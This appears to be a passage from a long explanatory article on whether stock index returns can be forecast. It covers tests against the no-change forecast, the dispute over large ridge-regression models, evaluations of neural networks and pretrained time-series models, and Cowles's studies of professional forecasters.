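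Todd Clark and Kenneth West corrected for this in 2007. Let e be the benchmark's error and g the model's forecast minus the benchmark's. The model's error is then e − g, and the difference in squared errors is

e² − (e − g)² = 2eg − g².

If the predictor is useless, e and g are unrelated and the first term, 2eg, averages zero. The expected difference is therefore minus the average of g², the squared error that the noise adds. Clark and West add g² back to each difference, which leaves 2eg, and test whether its average is above zero.

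The remainder is positive when the return and the model's forecast are on the same side of the historical mean. It is also twice the gain, relative to the historical mean, of a trader whose exposure is g. The Clark-West test thus resembles a test of timing skill, which explains why a model can pass it with a negative out-of-sample R². In the example with ten years of data, the predictor is real but the forecasts are less accurate than the mean. Passing the test is evidence that the variable contains information, but it doesn't establish that an investor should replace the historical mean with the regression.

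### Exchange rates and the case against squared errors

A 1983 study by Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff made the no-change forecast the standard benchmark for exchange rates. They used the leading economic models of the time to forecast the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen and the pound up to a year ahead. These models explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade. Meese and Rogoff even gave the models the actual later values of these variables, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. None of the models had reliably smaller errors than the forecast that the rate would not change.

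If Clark and West are right, a model with several coefficients and less than a decade of data starts at a disadvantage in such a comparison. The result was strong evidence that the models were useless for forecasting, but weaker evidence that money and interest rates are unrelated to exchange rates.

Another objection is that a model can lose on squared error and still win on direction or profit. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, make this case for stock returns, citing earlier work by Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner. The squared error depends on the size of the forecasts as well as their direction. Suppose a model predicts the ups and downs of the expected return perfectly but exaggerates them by a factor c. If a correctly scaled forecast would have an R² of R², the exaggerated one has

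(2c − c²) × R².

If the true R² is 0.5 percent and the model exaggerates its deviations from the mean fivefold, the out-of-sample R² is −7.5 percent. A trader who uses those deviations as positions has the same Sharpe ratio with or without the exaggeration, because it multiplies the gains and the risk by the same amount. The trader could correct for it by shrinking every position.

However, rescaling the forecasts would not help most models with a negative R². The R² is usually negative because of noise, which also ruins the trading results. In one of Kelly and colleagues' own examples, a plain regression on 15 standard predictors, refitted on recent months, had an out-of-sample R² of −9,764 percent. Trading on its forecasts produced a Sharpe ratio of −0.11.

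### Twelve thousand predictors, twelve months of data

Kelly and colleagues claimed that the remedy for such a failure is a much larger model. They forecast the monthly premium of a broad American index from 1926 to 2020 in the following steps:

1. Take 14 of Goyal and Welch's predictors and add last month's index return.
2. Multiply the 15 numbers by random weights, add them up, and take the sine and cosine of the total. Each set of weights gives two new predictors, so 6,000 sets give 12,000.
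3. Fit a regression on the last 12 months, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. This is called ridge regression.
4. Use the forecast as next month's position in the index.
5. Move forward a month and repeat. Do all this with 1,000 different draws of the random weights and average the results.

Twelve months of data can't determine 12,000 coefficients, because infinitely many combinations fit the data perfectly. Even without a penalty, the method uses the combination with the smallest coefficients. This keeps the forecasts small, whereas a regression with about as many predictors as months produces extreme ones.

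Kelly and colleagues argue that a larger model can better approximate the unknown formula linking the predictors to returns. They proved, under their assumptions, that this benefit outweighs the drawback of estimating more coefficients if the penalty is right. On the real index, the Sharpe ratio generally rose with the number of predictors and exceeded 0.4 for the largest models. The strategy also cut its position before 14 of 15 recessions.

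Their introduction describes a Sharpe ratio "improvement" of about 0.47 over buy-and-hold, but 0.47 appears later as the strategy's own ratio. Buy-and-hold had a higher ratio, 0.51, from 1931 to 2020, according to Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. The strategy's information ratio, a Sharpe ratio for the part of its return that a constant index position can't explain, is better evidence for it. This was about 0.3, with t-statistics of 2.6 to 2.9. An investor who combined the strategy with the index in the best proportions could have raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about 0.59 before costs.

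*Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that the result had drawn at least six critical papers by August 2025. The result was surprising because the predictors change slowly. The dividend-price ratio, for example, barely moves in a year, so 12 months of data should show almost nothing about how returns respond to it.

*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) shows that the model, like other regressions with more predictors than months, instead forecasts a weighted average of the returns in those months. Months whose predictors resemble today's get more weight. In a 12-month window, the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones, so the forecast is high after recent gains, as in a momentum rule. When the predictors have been volatile, no past month looks much like today, so all the weights shrink and the trader takes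 a smaller position.

Nagel imitated this with a formula that needs no regression. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the predictors. This simple rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 predictors in Nagel's version of the test. After Nagel accounted for the simple rule's returns, the large model's remaining advantage had a t-statistic of only 0.9. Both made nearly all their gains before the 1970s.

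The model might still have learned its momentum rule from the data, so Nagel ran two experiments. In one, Nagel added artificial returns to the index that made gains tend to reverse. A model that learns from the data should then have bet on reversals, but this one kept following recent gains and had an information ratio of −0.19. In the other, Nagel left the returns unchanged and randomized the signs of the monthly surprises in the predictors. This removes most of the predictors' information about the direction of returns but preserves how slowly the predictors move and when they are volatile. The information ratio was 0.23, almost as high as with the real predictors.

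Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. Kelly and colleagues had left out the constant a, so their model had to use its predictors even to represent the average return. When Guo and colleagues put the constant back, the forecasts closely followed the average return of the last 12 months. The returns of strategies based on the forecasts and on that average had a correlation of at least 0.86 over the full period, at every penalty they report. The forecasts' out-of-sample R² against that average was between −1 percent and zero.

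They also used the data to select the penalty each month. In 48 percent of months, the selected penalty was the largest one available, which reduces the model to the 12-month average. When they replaced the predictors with blocks from other, randomly chosen dates, two thirds of the 100 random versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with the real predictors.

Their analysis also explains why a larger model can look better when there is nothing to predict. If γ is the number of predictors divided by the number of months, and is above 1, then under simple assumptions the unpenalized model adds noise equal to

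1 / (γ − 1)

times the variance of returns. With 24 useless predictors and 12 months, γ is 2 and the noise doubles the squared error. With 12,000 useless predictors it adds only 0.1 percent. Accuracy improves with size because the forecasts come ever closer to the average, which is the best forecast when the predictors are worthless.

The "historical average" in these comparisons covers only 12 months and is itself a poor forecast. If returns are independent, its expected squared error is about 1/12 larger than the variance of returns, while that of a 50-year average is only 1/600 larger. A forecast with an R² of zero against the 12-month average would have an R² of about −8 percent against the 50-year average. Goyal and Welch's benchmark is much harder to beat than the one in this dispute.

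The short average is a momentum signal, and its record resembles that of the technical rules on the Dow. According to Guo and colleagues, trading on it gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 from 1931 to 1974, compared with 0.46 for buy-and-hold. From 1975 to 2020 it gave 0.35, compared with 0.56 for buy-and-hold.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that the earlier critics' challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. They say they omitted the constant on purpose, to stop the model from simply picking up momentum, according to lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025). That aim is reasonable, but Nagel's results suggest that the model picked up momentum anyway.

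Kelly and Malamud have a better answer to Daniel Buncic, who averaged the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance and found that small models then did as well as large ones. They reply that an average of many small models is itself a large model. This reply does not apply to Nagel's criticism, because with 12,000 predictors the forecasts hardly depend on the random draw.

The critics have not disproved the theorem, and Nagel acknowledges that large models may well be better at extracting a real pattern from enough data. But the critics have undermined the evidence that this model found one in the American index. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) compares models of this type with an even simpler benchmark, a forecast of zero, and notes that the R² of return forecasts rarely exceeds 5 percent.

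### Predictable returns in an efficient market

Returns can be predictable in an efficient market if the return that investors require changes over time. Lo and MacKinlay caution that their rejection of the random walk does not necessarily mean the market is inefficient, citing theoretical work by Stephen LeRoy and Robert Lucas.

Suppose investors require a premium of 3 percent a year in calm times and 9 percent in frightening times, and that each occurs half the time. The expected monthly premium then has a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for monthly returns. Someone who could tell which state the market was in could forecast monthly returns with an R² of 0.26 percent, and annual returns with an R² of about 3 percent if the states last long enough. Economists argue about predictability of this size.

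This explanation doesn't fit every pattern. A weekly autocorrelation of 30 percent implies that the expected return of the equally weighted index varied by about 0.6 percentage points from week to week, or about 30 points at an annual rate, and was often negative. Changing risk is unlikely to explain this, as with the fast rules on the Dow. Stale prices and high trading costs are more plausible explanations.

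### Why volatility is easier to forecast

Traders who expect an index to rise tomorrow buy today, which raises today's price and removes the rise they forecast. A trader who knows only that tomorrow will be turbulent has no reason to prefer buying to selling. Traders can profit from that knowledge through options, whose value depends on the size of future moves, but their trades mainly change option prices. Turbulent days can therefore keep following turbulent days for decades after everyone has noticed the pattern.

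Volatility is also much easier to measure than drift. The average change in the logarithm of the price depends only on the first and last prices, so collecting hourly instead of daily prices doesn't make the estimate of drift more accurate. If volatility is 17 percent a year, the standard error of that estimate after one year is 17 percentage points. The estimate of volatility uses every return. With n independent returns that follow a bell curve, its standard error is the volatility divided by √(2n), or about 0.8 points after 250 days. Fat tails make the volatility estimate less precise, but more frequent prices improve it.

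A volatility forecast contains a little information about direction. If the drift is 0.03 percent a day and returns follow a bell curve, the index rises on 52.4 percent of days when volatility is 0.5 percent a day, but on only 50.6 percent when it is 2 percent. Both figures are above one half, so the best forecast for any given day is still a rise.

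## Do neural networks and pretrained models beat the no-change forecast?

A neural network is a formula with many coefficients, which a computer adjusts until the formula's outputs fit past data. In two studies from November 2026, covering the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, no type of model had smaller errors on average than the forecast that the price won't change, even though published charts of network forecasts for stock indexes often look almost perfect.

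### Why the charts look almost perfect

A typical chart plots the predicted and actual index over several years, and the two lines nearly coincide. The no-change forecast produces the same picture, because its line is the actual one shifted a day to the right, which is a thousandth of the width of a 1,000-day chart.

The correlation between predicted and actual prices is misleading for the same reason. If the index level has a standard deviation of s over the test period and the typical daily change is d, the correlation between one close and the next is about

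1 − d² / (2s²).

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the S&P 500's close one day ahead on 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025. The typical daily change was 53 points, and the no-change forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual close. The formula gives this correlation if the level varied by about 720 points around its average, which is plausible for an index that rose from about 4,500 to more than 6,000. A longer test period usually raises the correlation even if the forecasts are no better, because the level varies more over a longer period.

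### Twenty-four network designs on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz tested plain recurrent networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). Both read a series day by day and carry a summary forward, but an LSTM also learns what to keep in the summary and what to drop. Each network's input was the last five days of nine series, including the closing price, expected volatility, interest rates, unemployment and three technical indicators. The training data ran from 2006 to the start of the test period.

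They tried 12 designs of each kind and trained each design 30 times from different random starting points, for a total of 720 networks. The table shows root mean squared errors, averaged over the 30 runs for the networks.

| Forecast | Error in index points |
|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 |
| Best recurrent network (three layers) | 53.97 |
| Best LSTM (one layer) | 54.06 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 |
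| Worst network design | 58.79 |

The best network's forecast skill relative to the no-change forecast was therefore −1.5 percent. (Sitaula and Opitz also give an error of 54.62 for the same network in one passage, which would make its skill slightly worse.) The index rose by roughly 1.6 points a day, but adding this drift to each no-change forecast would have lowered the benchmark's error by only about 0.02 points.

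The networks may not be worse than the no-change forecast. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten networks of each of the two best designs, the errors were 53.71 and 53.90. Diebold-Mariano tests against no change gave p-values of 0.25 and 0.18, and Sitaula and Opitz acknowledge that 966 days are too few to settle so small a difference. A model that has to estimate its coefficients also starts at a disadvantage, as Clark and West pointed out. The results are good evidence that these networks weren't worth using in those years, but weaker evidence that the nine series contain no information about the next day.

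The linear models may have done badly because they forecast the level of the index instead of its change. In the training years the index ranged from about 700 to 4,500 points, and for most of the test period it was near or above the top of that range. If a regression gives the last close a coefficient of 0.995 instead of 1, its forecast is 15 points too low when the index is 3,000 points above its training average. That raises the typical error from 53.2 to 55.2 points. A model that forecasts changes avoids this problem.

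### How 55 points can become 34

Sitaula and Opitz describe three practices that they say can lower a reported forecast error from its correct value of about 55 points to about 34. The lower figure would look like a 36 percent improvement on the true no-change error. They don't report the runs behind the 34, so it is best read as an estimate.

Some researchers smooth the price series with wavelets, separating fast fluctuations from slow ones and removing the small fast ones. Smoothing the training prices is legitimate, but if the researchers also smooth the test prices, the error measures how far the forecast is from prices at which nobody could trade. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothing the test prices lowers the error by 10 to 20 points.

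A simpler kind of smoothing shows how this works. Replace each close with the average of three closes: the day before, the day itself and the day after. If the index follows a random walk and the next two daily changes are e₁ and e₂, today's real close misses tomorrow's smoothed value by

(2e₁ + e₂) / 3.

The typical size of this error is √5/3, or about 0.75, times a daily change, so the no-change forecast's error falls from 53 to 40 points. If the forecaster also uses smoothed prices as inputs, today's value already includes tomorrow's close, and the error falls to 31 points, although the no-change forecast involves no learning in either case.

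Leaving out the no-change forecast keeps readers from seeing that smoothing would have helped that forecast as much as it helped the model. Sitaula and Opitz describe all three practices as lowering the reported error, but omitting a benchmark doesn't change the model's own error.

The last practice is to report only the best of many training runs. The lowest of 30 errors is on average about two standard deviations below the mean. The best LSTM design had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, so we would expect its best run to score about 52.9 and appear to beat the no-change forecast. The best of 180 single-layer recurrent networks scored 52.99. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this practice lowers the error by 1 to 3 points, so smoothing must account for most of the drop from 55 to 34.

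### Pretrained models on index futures

A pretrained time-series model, also called a foundation model, learns from a huge collection of series from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. Financial data makes up less than 1 percent of the training data for most general models, according to *Kronos* (2025), which introduced a model trained only on market data.

Upadhyay tested five general models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. The models forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, usually from the last 400 minutes of trading. Each model received four versions of the input: prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and returns measured over equal amounts of trading volume instead of equal lengths of time. The five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets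 made 160 combinations.

Upadhyay fixed the plan before seeing any forecasts on the test data, which ran from January 2025 to April or May 2026. A combination succeeded only if its mean absolute error was at least 0.5 percent below the no-change forecast's, with a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below the no-change forecast's error. The plan is less reliable evidence than one filed with a public registry because Upadhyay logged it only locally and didn't keep earlier versions.

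None of the 160 combinations beat the no-change forecast. The closest had an error 0.7 percent higher, and all 160 confidence intervals lay entirely in the range where the model's error is larger. The SPA test, which allows for the number of models tried, gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets, but this adds little because the test always gives 1 when no candidate beats the benchmark in the data. The test also left out the combinations that used plain prices. On 39 later days in September and October 2026, none of 120 combinations beat the no-change forecast.

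The models did worse than no change because they forecast moves that were too large. If a forecast has no relation to the return and varies k times as much, it multiplies the root mean squared error by

√(1 + k²).

Random forecasts an eighth as variable as the returns would therefore be about 0.8 percent worse than no change, close to the best of the 160. Upadhyay tested Kronos separately on data from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts varied about 1.5 times as much as the returns, so by this formula its error would be 1.8 times that of no change. The actual ratio was 1.72. A Kronos model trained from scratch on Nasdaq futures had a ratio of 1.10, still worse than no change.

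Upadhyay also gave the models real one-minute moves with random signs, so there was no direction to predict. The models forecast moves about as large as those they forecast on the real data.

A good forecast of an index return should be almost flat. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a forecast is scaled to minimize its squared error, the ratio of its standard deviation to that of the return equals its correlation with the return. With a correlation of 0.05, the forecast should vary only a twentieth as much as the return, and it lowers the root mean squared error by about 0.1 percent. Upadhyay's threshold of 0.5 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 if returns follow a bell curve. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) considers the case where past prices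 contain no information about the average future return. The forecast with the smallest squared error is then a flat line at the last price, however flexible the model, so a network that learned perfectly from such data would reproduce the no-change forecast.

### A significant signal with a small profit

The daily Nasdaq-100 trades described earlier used the pretrained model Kronos. The rank correlation between its forecasts and the next day's returns, which compares how the two are ordered, was 0.116 (p = 0.015). It had been 0.133 on the earlier development data, so the signal appeared to hold up.

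Yet trading on the forecasts earned only $4,682, against $13,587 for always holding a long position. Upadhyay's plan required a profit above $16,219, the 95th percentile for random trading, so the forecasts failed this test.

That requirement was hard to meet even for a forecaster with skill. The random results imply that profit had a standard deviation of about $9,900. If the correlation of 0.116 was real and returns followed a bell curve, the expected profit after costs was about $16,500, which gave the forecasts about an even chance of passing. The actual profit was 1.2 standard deviations below the expected profit and half a standard deviation above zero, so it is compatible with some skill or none. But holding the contract would have been much more profitable than trading on these forecasts.

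Later data gave conflicting results. Over the next 119 sessions of Nasdaq futures, the correlation was −0.008. In S&P 500 futures, it was 0.034 in the main test but 0.228 over 136 later sessions (p = 0.004). Trading in those later sessions earned $3,049, compared with $418 for always being long and $1,833 for the 95th percentile of random trading. Upadhyay doesn't claim this as evidence of skill, because it was one of four results examined after the main test had failed. Multiplying the p-value by four to correct for this still gives only 0.016, so the signal is worth testing on new data.

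### Accuracy measures that reward the wrong thing

Upadhyay found that several standard measures made the pretrained models look skillful. The correlation between predicted and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model, but it was even higher for the no-change forecast.

The within-day rank correlation, which was high for a trivial mean-reversion rule even on prices with random signs, also overstated Kronos's skill. It was 0.188 for Kronos's forecasts of half-hour moves in 2023 and 2024, although Kronos's errors on the same data were 1.72 times those of the no-change forecast. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, the correlation was −0.032.

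A coin-toss market shows where the high scores come from. In this market, a price starts the day at 100 and then makes two moves, each equally likely to be up 1 or down 1. A forecaster makes one forecast before each move, and the lower of the two forecasts is always the one made at the higher price.

| Moves | Price at each forecast | Higher forecast | Larger move | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
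| Up, up | 100, 101 | First | Equal | Tie |
| Up, down | 100, 101 | First | First | Right |
| Down, up | 100, 99 | Second | Second | Right |
| Down, down | 100, 99 | Second | Equal | Tie |

The ranking is never wrong, although nobody can predict the coin. If the first move is up, the price is higher at the second forecast, so the second forecast is automatically the lower one. The first forecast then gets credit for a rise that had not happened when the forecaster made it. Upadhyay proves that with n forecasts a day and steps of variance σ², the expected covariance between these forecasts and the next moves is

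σ²(n − 1) / (2n).

This is 0.25 for the two forecasts in the table. Upadhyay recommends ranking either the forecasts from all days together or many assets at the same moment, and then comparing the result with prices that have random signs.

A weak benchmark can mislead in the same way. Moirai's forecasts of volatility over the next five minutes were 2 to 3 percent better than those of a standard volatility model, enough to meet the criterion in Upadhyay's plan. However, Moirai's inputs were returns already divided by a running estimate of recent volatility, and that estimate alone was a better forecast than Moirai's.

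### Planted signals and undetectable edges

Upadhyay checked what these tests could detect by planting a pattern in artificial prices. The price moves had the sizes of real one-minute moves, but each repeated the previous move's direction with a chosen probability. A detection required a smaller absolute error than the no-change forecast, a significant Diebold-Mariano test and a significant rank correlation. The table shows how many of 11 artificial series led to a detection. The perfect forecaster was given the pattern, and the regression had been fitted to similar artificial data.

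| Market and horizon | Chance of repeating | Perfect forecaster | Regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pretrained models did better than the counts suggest. When the chance of repeating was 80 percent, nearly all their five-minute forecasts had errors 2 to 5 percent smaller than the no-change forecast's, compared with 7 to 9 percent smaller for the perfect forecaster. The models had found part of the pattern but usually failed the Diebold-Mariano test, which uses squared errors. At 30 minutes, TiRex and Chronos-2 were 7 to 12 percent worse than the no-change forecast.

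The pattern is also much harder to use at 30 minutes. If a rise counts as +1 and a fall as −1, the expected direction k minutes after a one-minute rise is 0.6ᵏ, where 0.6 is the 80 percent chance of repeating minus the 20 percent chance of reversing. These expectations add up to 1.4 one-minute moves after five minutes and never exceed 1.5, while the typical total move is about three times as large after 30 minutes as after five. If all one-minute moves are the same size, a perfect forecast has a correlation of 0.38 with the five-minute return but only 0.14 with the 30-minute return. Upadhyay's perfect forecaster scored close to these values.

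The tests rarely detected even the perfect forecaster when moves repeated less than about 60 percent of the time, but a much smaller edge could still be profitable. Upadhyay put the cost of buying and selling a Nasdaq contract at 0.85 points, which is about 0.004 percent at an index level of 20,000. The median half-hour move was 0.124 percent in 2023 and 2024. If the trader is equally accurate on large and small moves, a hit rate of 51.7 percent covers the cost. With about 4,000 half-hour forecasts in the main test, the smallest hit rate we could detect with 80 percent power is 52 percent, so a slightly profitable rule could go undetected. Trading S&P 500 futures costs more relative to their moves, and the same calculation at an index level of 6,000 gives a break-even hit rate of about 57 percent.

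Upadhyay also estimated the profit from always trading in the direction of the forecast and closing the position at the end of the forecast period. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was above trading costs in 60 percent of the Nasdaq combinations and 29 percent of the S&P 500 ones. The study found no profitable edge, but these results don't rule one out.

### A large gain on Nepal's index

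Malla, Kayastha and colleagues (2026) report much better results for Nepal's main stock index in *XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation*. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team gave it the last 20 daily returns and a few technical indicators, and refitted it every day on all earlier data. The test covered the last fifth of 6,393 trading days, ending in November 2025. The team dates its start to mid-2022, but a fifth of the record would reach back to about 2020.

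The best version had a hit rate of 65 percent and a root mean squared error of 1.345 percent. Malla and colleagues compared it with two linear models and four neural networks but not with the no-change forecast. We can work out approximately how that would have done. They report an R² of 0.206, which compares the squared error with the variance of the test returns. The standard deviation of those returns must therefore have been

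1.345 / √(1 − 0.206) = 1.51 percent.

The average daily return was close to zero, so the no-change forecast would have roughly this error too. XGBoost's error was about 11 percent lower, so the lack of a no-change benchmark doesn't explain this result.

Malla and colleagues tried six versions, with hit rates from 51 to 65 percent. Choosing the best version after the test doesn't explain the 65 percent either. Over about 1,280 days, the standard error of a hit rate is 1.4 points, so 65 percent is far beyond what luck could produce in six attempts. But the results were very sensitive to small changes in the setup. Using 30 past returns instead of 20 lowered the R² from 0.21 to 0.08.

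Stale prices, an obvious possible explanation in a small market where many shares trade rarely, should produce simple autocorrelation. The linear models could have used that, but their R² was about zero, so any real pattern must be more complicated.

Accidentally using future data could also explain the result. The most important input was the average return over ten days. If that average included the day XGBoost was forecasting, its correlation with that day's return would be 1/√10, or 0.32, even if the index followed a random walk. That is enough for an R² of 10 percent. Malla and colleagues state that every input uses only past data, and they have published their code, so other researchers can check.

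They did not test any trades. If XGBoost was equally accurate on large and small moves, a trader who could go long and short would have gained about 0.33 percent a day before costs, or roughly 75 percent a year without compounding. Such a large gain on a public index needs to be tested with real trading costs and prices at which an investor could have bought the shares.

### One index or thousands of shares

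Most other reports of success with pretrained models concern individual shares. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, forecast the daily returns of five large American companies up to 20 days ahead, in ten periods between August 2024 and February 2026. They calculated returns in two ways for each company, which gave ten comparisons. Pretrained models had the lowest error in eight, ahead of networks trained on each company's own history.

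Few of these models beat the no-change forecast, which for returns means forecasting zero. Of ten significance tests, only those for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Google were positive, both with a p-value of 0.042. Neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, which requires a p-value below 0.005.

The ranking is also doubtful. Dividing a model's error by one minus its skill gives the error of the no-change forecast, which should be the same for every model tested on the same stock and days. For Apple, it is 1.01 percent for TimesFM and 1.22 percent for Chronos, so the models seem to have been tested on different days or different data. TimesFM had the lowest error in the Apple comparisons, but its skill was about −3 percent, while Chronos's was slightly positive.

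Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, used daily returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. On American shares, Chronos without further training had an out-of-sample R² between −47 and −1.4 percent, depending on how many past days of data it was given. A decision-tree model had an R² slightly below zero for every length of past data, and a hit rate of about 51 percent. Yet buying the shares it ranked highest and selling short those it ranked lowest returned 42 to 47 percent a year before costs. The same kind of portfolio returned 37 percent with a Chronos model trained from scratch on financial data, and at most 20 percent with the original large model.

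Forecasts this weak can produce such returns because the trader bets on many shares at once. If a trader places N independent bets a day, each with a correlation of ρ between forecast and return, the annual Sharpe ratio before costs is about

ρ × √(252 × N).

With a correlation of 0.02, one bet a day on an index gives a ratio of 0.3, while 400 independent bets a day give 6.3. Shares move together, so thousands of them may amount to only a few hundred independent bets. With only one bet a day, an index trader needs a far more accurate forecast to reach the same ratio.

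These portfolios trade every day, and trading costs take much of the profit. In Rahimikia and colleagues' cost comparisons, some versions still made money with costs of 0.2 percent, but all lost money at 0.4 percent.

Wan and colleagues show that a model can rank shares well while doing far worse than the no-change forecast on squared error. They forecast hourly returns of 1,000 American shares from late 2022 to early 2026. A network trained to minimize squared error produced nearly flat forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.046 with actual returns across shares. Adding a reward for correct ranking raised the correlation to 0.126 but more than tripled the squared error. The same kind of network trained on squared error reached a correlation of 0.53 when it forecast changes in trading volume, so the network alone doesn't explain the flat return forecasts. The ranking reward doesn't help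 someone who trades only an index, because there are no other assets to rank it against.

Upadhyay cites a 2025 evaluation by Ben Marconi in which two pretrained models were competitive on some financial tasks without further training, but specialized models did as well. Upadhyay also cites a 2026 comparison by Kamil Konat and Grzegorz Sarwas, in which four pretrained models failed to beat the random walk on 19 bonds, currencies and similar instruments.

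## Have professional forecasters and AI trading agents beaten random choices?

Most professional forecasters have not beaten random choices, but the economist who first made the comparison later accepted that one long forecasting record was due to more than luck. In the longest test of AI trading agents, those built on language models generally did worse than buy-and-hold. The shorter tests cover too few months to tell skill from luck.

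### Shuffled cards and 24 publications

Cowles (1933), in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, tracked the advice of 24 financial publications from January 1928 to June 1932. To find out what luck alone could do, Cowles used shuffled cards to create 24 imaginary forecasters. For each one, he drew from cards numbered for the weeks of the period to pick the dates on which its advice changed, about as often as a real forecaster's did. He then drew again to set how much money to keep in stocks until the next change. ETF Trends (2013) notes that this was more than a decade before scientists at Los Alamos first used simulation with random numbers, now called the Monte Carlo method.

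As a group, the publications did 4 percent a year worse than the average random record. According to passages quoted by the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, the most successful publication did no better than the best of the 24 imaginary forecasters, and the worst publications tended to lose more than the worst imaginary forecaster.

The publications gave bad advice for those years, but their timing may have been no worse than random, because higher exposure to stocks could explain the whole shortfall. The average random record is equivalent to keeping half the money in stocks, at least as Cowles defined it in a later study. American share prices fell by roughly 70 percent over the period, or about 24 percent a year. A forecaster with no timing skill who kept a constant 65 percent in stocks would have trailed the half-invested record by about 0.15 × 24, or 3.6 points a year. The publications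 may have been more optimistic than that. In 1931, when the market fell 54 percent, they made sixteen bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones.

Cowles also tested professionals who picked individual shares. Sixteen financial services made about 7,500 recommendations, which trailed the average share by 1.43 percent a year. The choices of twenty fire insurance companies trailed it by 1.20 percent.

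### Hamilton's ninety calls

William Peter Hamilton, an editor of The Wall Street Journal, was the best-known advocate of the Dow Theory, which holds that rising and falling markets persist for long periods and that patterns in the Dow's industrial and transportation averages show when they turn. Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* reports that Cowles reviewed 26 years of Hamilton's editorials and found that half of his 90 calls were right. Following them from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12 percent a year, compared with 15.5 percent from holding the stocks in the Dow.

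Ninety calls are too few to rule out useful skill. The standard error of the hit rate is 5.3 percentage points, so a forecaster who scored 50 percent could have a true accuracy of almost 59 percent. The comparison of returns is also unfair to Hamilton, as Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar pointed out in *The Dow Theory* (1998). Cowles compared Hamilton with an investor who was always fully invested, although Hamilton's advice often kept investors out of the market. According to Dimand and Veloce, Robert Rhea, another Dow theorist, had published a similar objection in 1933.

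Suppose cash paid 4.5 percent a year, an invented but plausible rate. A random strategy matched to Hamilton's average exposure, e, would have earned about 4.5 + 11e percent, which equals Hamilton's 12 percent when e is 0.68. If Hamilton's average exposure was below 68 percent, his timing gain was positive even though his return was lower than buy-and-hold's.

Brown and colleagues measured the gain as alpha, the return beyond what a strategy's exposure to the market would have earned. Shalen, an economist at the Chicago Board of Trade, gives their estimate as 4.04 percent and adds that Hamilton's portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market. Brown and colleagues also classified 255 editorials as bullish, bearish or neutral and found that Hamilton was right about 60 percent of the time, according to LeCompte in *Classic Research*. Cowles had scored only 90 calls, so the two hit rates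 don't measure exactly the same thing. Both also depend on how readers who knew what the market did next interpreted the old editorials.

Brown and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate Hamilton's calls and ran it on later prices. It beat buy-and-hold by 4.4 percentage points a year from 1930 to 1997, according to a news excerpt in NYU Stern's *Prof. Stephen Brown's research on the Dow Theory is featured*. But LeCompte's summary says that trading costs rule out large excess returns after 1929, especially since the 1970s, although the method reduced volatility. Shalen reports that the results varied from decade to decade and were better in severe bear markets. The network learned mainly to sell after falls and buy after rises, so it resembles the trend-following rules that also did well on the early Dow.

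### The forecaster Cowles accepted

Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, extended the records of 11 forecasters. Seven of the records covered the 15½ years to July 1943, and the other four covered about 11 years. Two readers independently graded how bullish each forecast was, and their average grade set the share of money in stocks. The share was 100 percent for a fully bullish forecast, 50 percent for a doubtful one and zero for a fully bearish one.

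Cowles no longer needed cards, because the average of all possible forecasts can be calculated directly. If the market changes by x in a week, the random record changes by x/2, and the record of a forecaster with a share q in stocks changes by qx. Cowles compounded both records over the whole period and divided one by the other.

On average, the 11 forecasters beat the random record by 0.2 percent a year. The best led by 6.02 percent and the worst trailed by 5.62 percent. Cowles discounted the best result because it was the best of 11, and a rough calculation supports this. If annual volatility was 25 percent, an unskilled forecaster who was always fully in or out of the market would differ from the half-invested record by 12.5 percentage points in a typical year. Over 15½ years, the average annual gap would have a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. We would expect the luckiest of 11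 such forecasters to lead by about 5 percentage points a year.

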